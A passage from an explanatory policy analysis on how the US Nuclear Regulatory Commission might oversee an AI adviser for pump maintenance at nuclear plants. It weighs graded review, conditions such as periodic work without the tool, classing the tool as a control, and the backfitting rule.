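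**Graded review.** This option considers harm along with other factors, such as how mature the technology is and how much the software does by itself. On the chart in the three regulators' paper, the pump tool would fall in the region of serious failures and low autonomy, where the examples include systems that help maintain safety equipment. People have time to verify the output, but an undetected error could significantly affect safety, so the regulators called for a robust verification process.

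Almost everyone supports grading in principle, partly because the word can mean different things. Slider and Voelsing called a "graded and flexible" framework essential, mainly to leave room for many kinds of AI and encourage innovation. A critic would worry about how much such a framework leaves to the owner. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, made that objection about experimental reactors in the group's *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), after the Department of Energy replaced detailed requirements with standards the group considered vague and hard to enforce. For the pump tool, the practical difference is whether "verification" means a signature or an analysis of the raw vibration readings.

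The NRC could let the owner install the tool but attach conditions to its use. There is a precedent in the safety parameter display, which owners could build to non-safety standards as long as crews also trained without it. For the pump adviser, the NRC might require the plant to keep its periodic inspections and have engineers regularly analyse a set of pumps without the tool. Analysing thirty pumps each quarter, at 40 minutes a pump, would take 80 hours a year. If these measures cut the share of errors that engineers accept to 40% and the share that later checks miss to 30%, 1.2 bad postponements would remain, even if the software did not improve. Unnecessary repairs would offset some of the gain, since more sceptical engineers also reject more good advice.

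Working without the tool also preserves the ability to disagree with it. Bye wonders whether a generation that has only monitored and reviewed will still be able to step in. In his paper, he describes giving his abstract to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and asking it to write the paper. The draft concluded that AI redefines the boundaries of plant operation. After thinking about it, Bye disagreed and threw the draft away, which he could do because he knew the subject. He also suggests, as "a wild idea", having a language model give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. This would be an interesting experiment on a simulator, but it would add a hazard in a working control room.

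Conditions set by regulators are only as effective as the checks on them. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Lyman objected to a change under which plants would run their own security exercises while the NRC watched, and compared the result to professional wrestling. He was not discussing AI, but drills in which operators work without an AI adviser could have the same problem if plant managers chose the pumps, set the pass mark and reported the results. Inspectors could reduce the risk by choosing a few of the cases themselves.

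To treat a pump adviser fully as a control, the NRC would have to write a new definition or class the tool as safety-related, because bearing repairs do not directly affect reactivity or power and so fall outside the present legal definition of a reactor's controls. The developer would then have to show a level of reliability that nobody yet knows how to calculate for an AI component, so the plant would probably not use the tool. If engineers working alone make 30 wrong postponements a year, the figure used earlier, and later checks miss half, 15 would reach the pumps each year, five times as many as under the present rules. These errors would be independent, though, and so less likely to disable two pumps at once. Full treatment as control looks better where conventional software can do the job, or where a crew has no time to check the advice and no backstop would correct a mistake.

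Treating heavy reliance as control could also make it less clear who is responsible. The three regulators observed that once a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour. If the law described the software as in control, owners and engineers could try to blame it for a bad repair decision, unless the rule clearly stated that their duties were unchanged.

Regulators could combine rating by harm with conditions of use. The rating would pick out the pump adviser and leave the document search alone, and the conditions would address how engineers use the adviser. Making this mandatory at existing plants, though, would probably require the NRC to satisfy its backfitting rule, section 50.109. Under that rule, the agency generally has to show that a new requirement would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. How much protection would increase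 depends on how often engineers accept wrong advice, which plants are not required to measure.
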